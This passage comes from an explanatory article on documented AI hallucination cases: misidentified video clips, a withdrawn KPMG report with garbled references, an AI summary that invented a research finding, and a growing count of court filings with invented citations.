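| Palestinian flags at Pope Francis's funeral in April 2025 | A crowd in December 2023 |

The date of an earlier copy would have ruled out the second and fourth descriptions, since footage can't show an event that hadn't yet happened. To rule out the other two, the system needed to know where the clips were filmed. Full Fact had covered these clips before it ran its tests, so a web search could have found this information. Google replied that the visual search was at fault because it had returned posts that paired a matching picture with a false caption. If so, the system found the right clip but took its description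 from unreliable sources.

Some clips did not show real events. Scenes from the military video game *Arma 3* often circulate as war footage. For two frames taken moments apart in one such clip, Lens described an air-defence system and a SpaceX rocket launch. Matching pictures to events more accurately would not have helped, because the correct answer was that the event didn't exist.

### The references in a KPMG report

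In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. It later withdrew the report instead of correcting it. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had told the *Financial Times* that the report's descriptions of their AI use were wrong.

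GPTZero, a company that sells a tool for checking references, had gone through all 45 in the report. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* judges five of them accurate. Another 28 are garbled versions of real sources, usually with a made-up title, and 12 are too vague to trace. GPTZero also judged whether the sources it could trace support the report's text, although its table has no label for one of them, on Singapore Airlines. Combining the two sets of judgements gives this table:

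| Reference | Source supports the text | Partly | Does not | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Garbled (28) | 10 | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| Untraceable (12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Five accurate references are too few to compare rates, but a program that only looked up titles would have approved two references whose sources don't support the text and rejected at least ten whose sources support it. GPTZero acknowledges that consulting firms cite selectively, so some sources may have been meant to support only part of a passage.

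Several errors involve sources about the wrong target. The report describes an AI system run by the Austrian electricity company Verbund, but the source is about Qurrent, a start-up that Verbund had invested in. Another source, on the Dutch telecoms company KPN, mentions "agents", but they are human employees. Anyone who opened either source would have seen the mistake from the names in it.

GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool produced the references. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that it remains unconfirmed which system was involved and to what extent. KPMG said it was investigating and that it expects staff to verify sources. By then, trade publications and a Czech newspaper had covered the report, and ChatGPT and Gemini were citing it. A system that searches for information about UBS's use of AI could therefore find several pages that appear to agree but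 are all based on the withdrawn report.

KPMG is not the only organization to have had this problem. The consulting firm EY withdrew a report with apparently fake footnotes, and South Africa withdrew its national AI policy after at least six of its 67 academic references turned out to be made up. The OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) records similar problems in four PwC reports.

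### A finding that the paper doesn't contain

In April 2026 Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a research paper he had co-written, and Claude replied that the paper proved that poetry improves memory by 27%. Illingworth (2026) explains in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* that the paper analyses poems about environmental change from workshops with two community groups. It didn't study memory and contains no figure of 27%.

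The paper was real and was the right one, but it didn't support Claude's summary. Checking that the reference existed would have revealed only a wrong year, 2019 instead of 2018. Illingworth doesn't say whether he gave Claude the full text or only the title, so it's unclear whether Claude misread the paper or wrote the summary without reading it. He says he caught the error only because he was the author. In his own use, invented references have since almost disappeared, and the usual problem now is summaries that overstate their sources.

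### Invented citations in court

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the most widely used count of court cases involving invented material, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

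In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned them, they submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most such cases involve people without a lawyer, but professionals still make the mistake. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a *Guardian* report from November about a senior crown prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case to the High Court in London. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search.

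The quarterly number of decisions in Charlotin's database fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the fall mainly to better AI tools. The latest figures will probably rise because he adds older decisions as he finds them. Vaquill (2026) counted 2,184 entries in the database on 10 October. It has since grown by 150 but has only 117 entries for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must be decisions from before October.

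Errors may also be getting harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a US appeals court, which said in February that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law. Checking whether a case exists takes seconds, but finding a false quotation requires reading the case.

Courts have responded faster than data protection regulators. In June a US appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, adding that an earlier admission might have reduced the penalty. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a state court rule that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist. Judges can act quickly because whoever signs a filing is clearly responsible for it, regardless of which tool wrote it, whereas the law on who is responsible for a chatbot's statement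 about a private person is still unsettled.

### Who discovers the errors

These cases prove that the failures happen and can lead to harm, such as a lost concert or a fine, but they can't show how common the failures are.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* uses an earlier version of Charlotin's count to estimate a rate of about one known case for every 41,000 US court cases since January 2023. Clio acknowledges that this counts only the errors someone caught. The current total of 2,334 would imply about 4,700 filings with invented citations if courts noticed half of them, and about 47,000 if they noticed one in twenty. The rate also doesn't measure how risky it is to use AI for a filing, because nobody knows how many of the 41,000 cases involved it.

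The known cases also come from situations where errors are unusually easy to prove. Bernklau and Holmen asked about themselves, and Illingworth asked about his own paper. UBS knew which AI systems it used. In court, the other side has a reason to look up every citation, and Full Fact chose videos it had already investigated. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases &amp; Fake Citations Tracker*, gives a similar warning about his own collection, in which 64% of entries concern people or companies without a lawyer. That share doesn't show that they make more mistakes than lawyers.

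MacIsaac learned of the overview only because the First Nation confronted him with it. A landlord who reads that Maria Keller has a fraud conviction may let the flat to someone else. Keller would have no reason to look for the answer, and nobody would add her case to a database.
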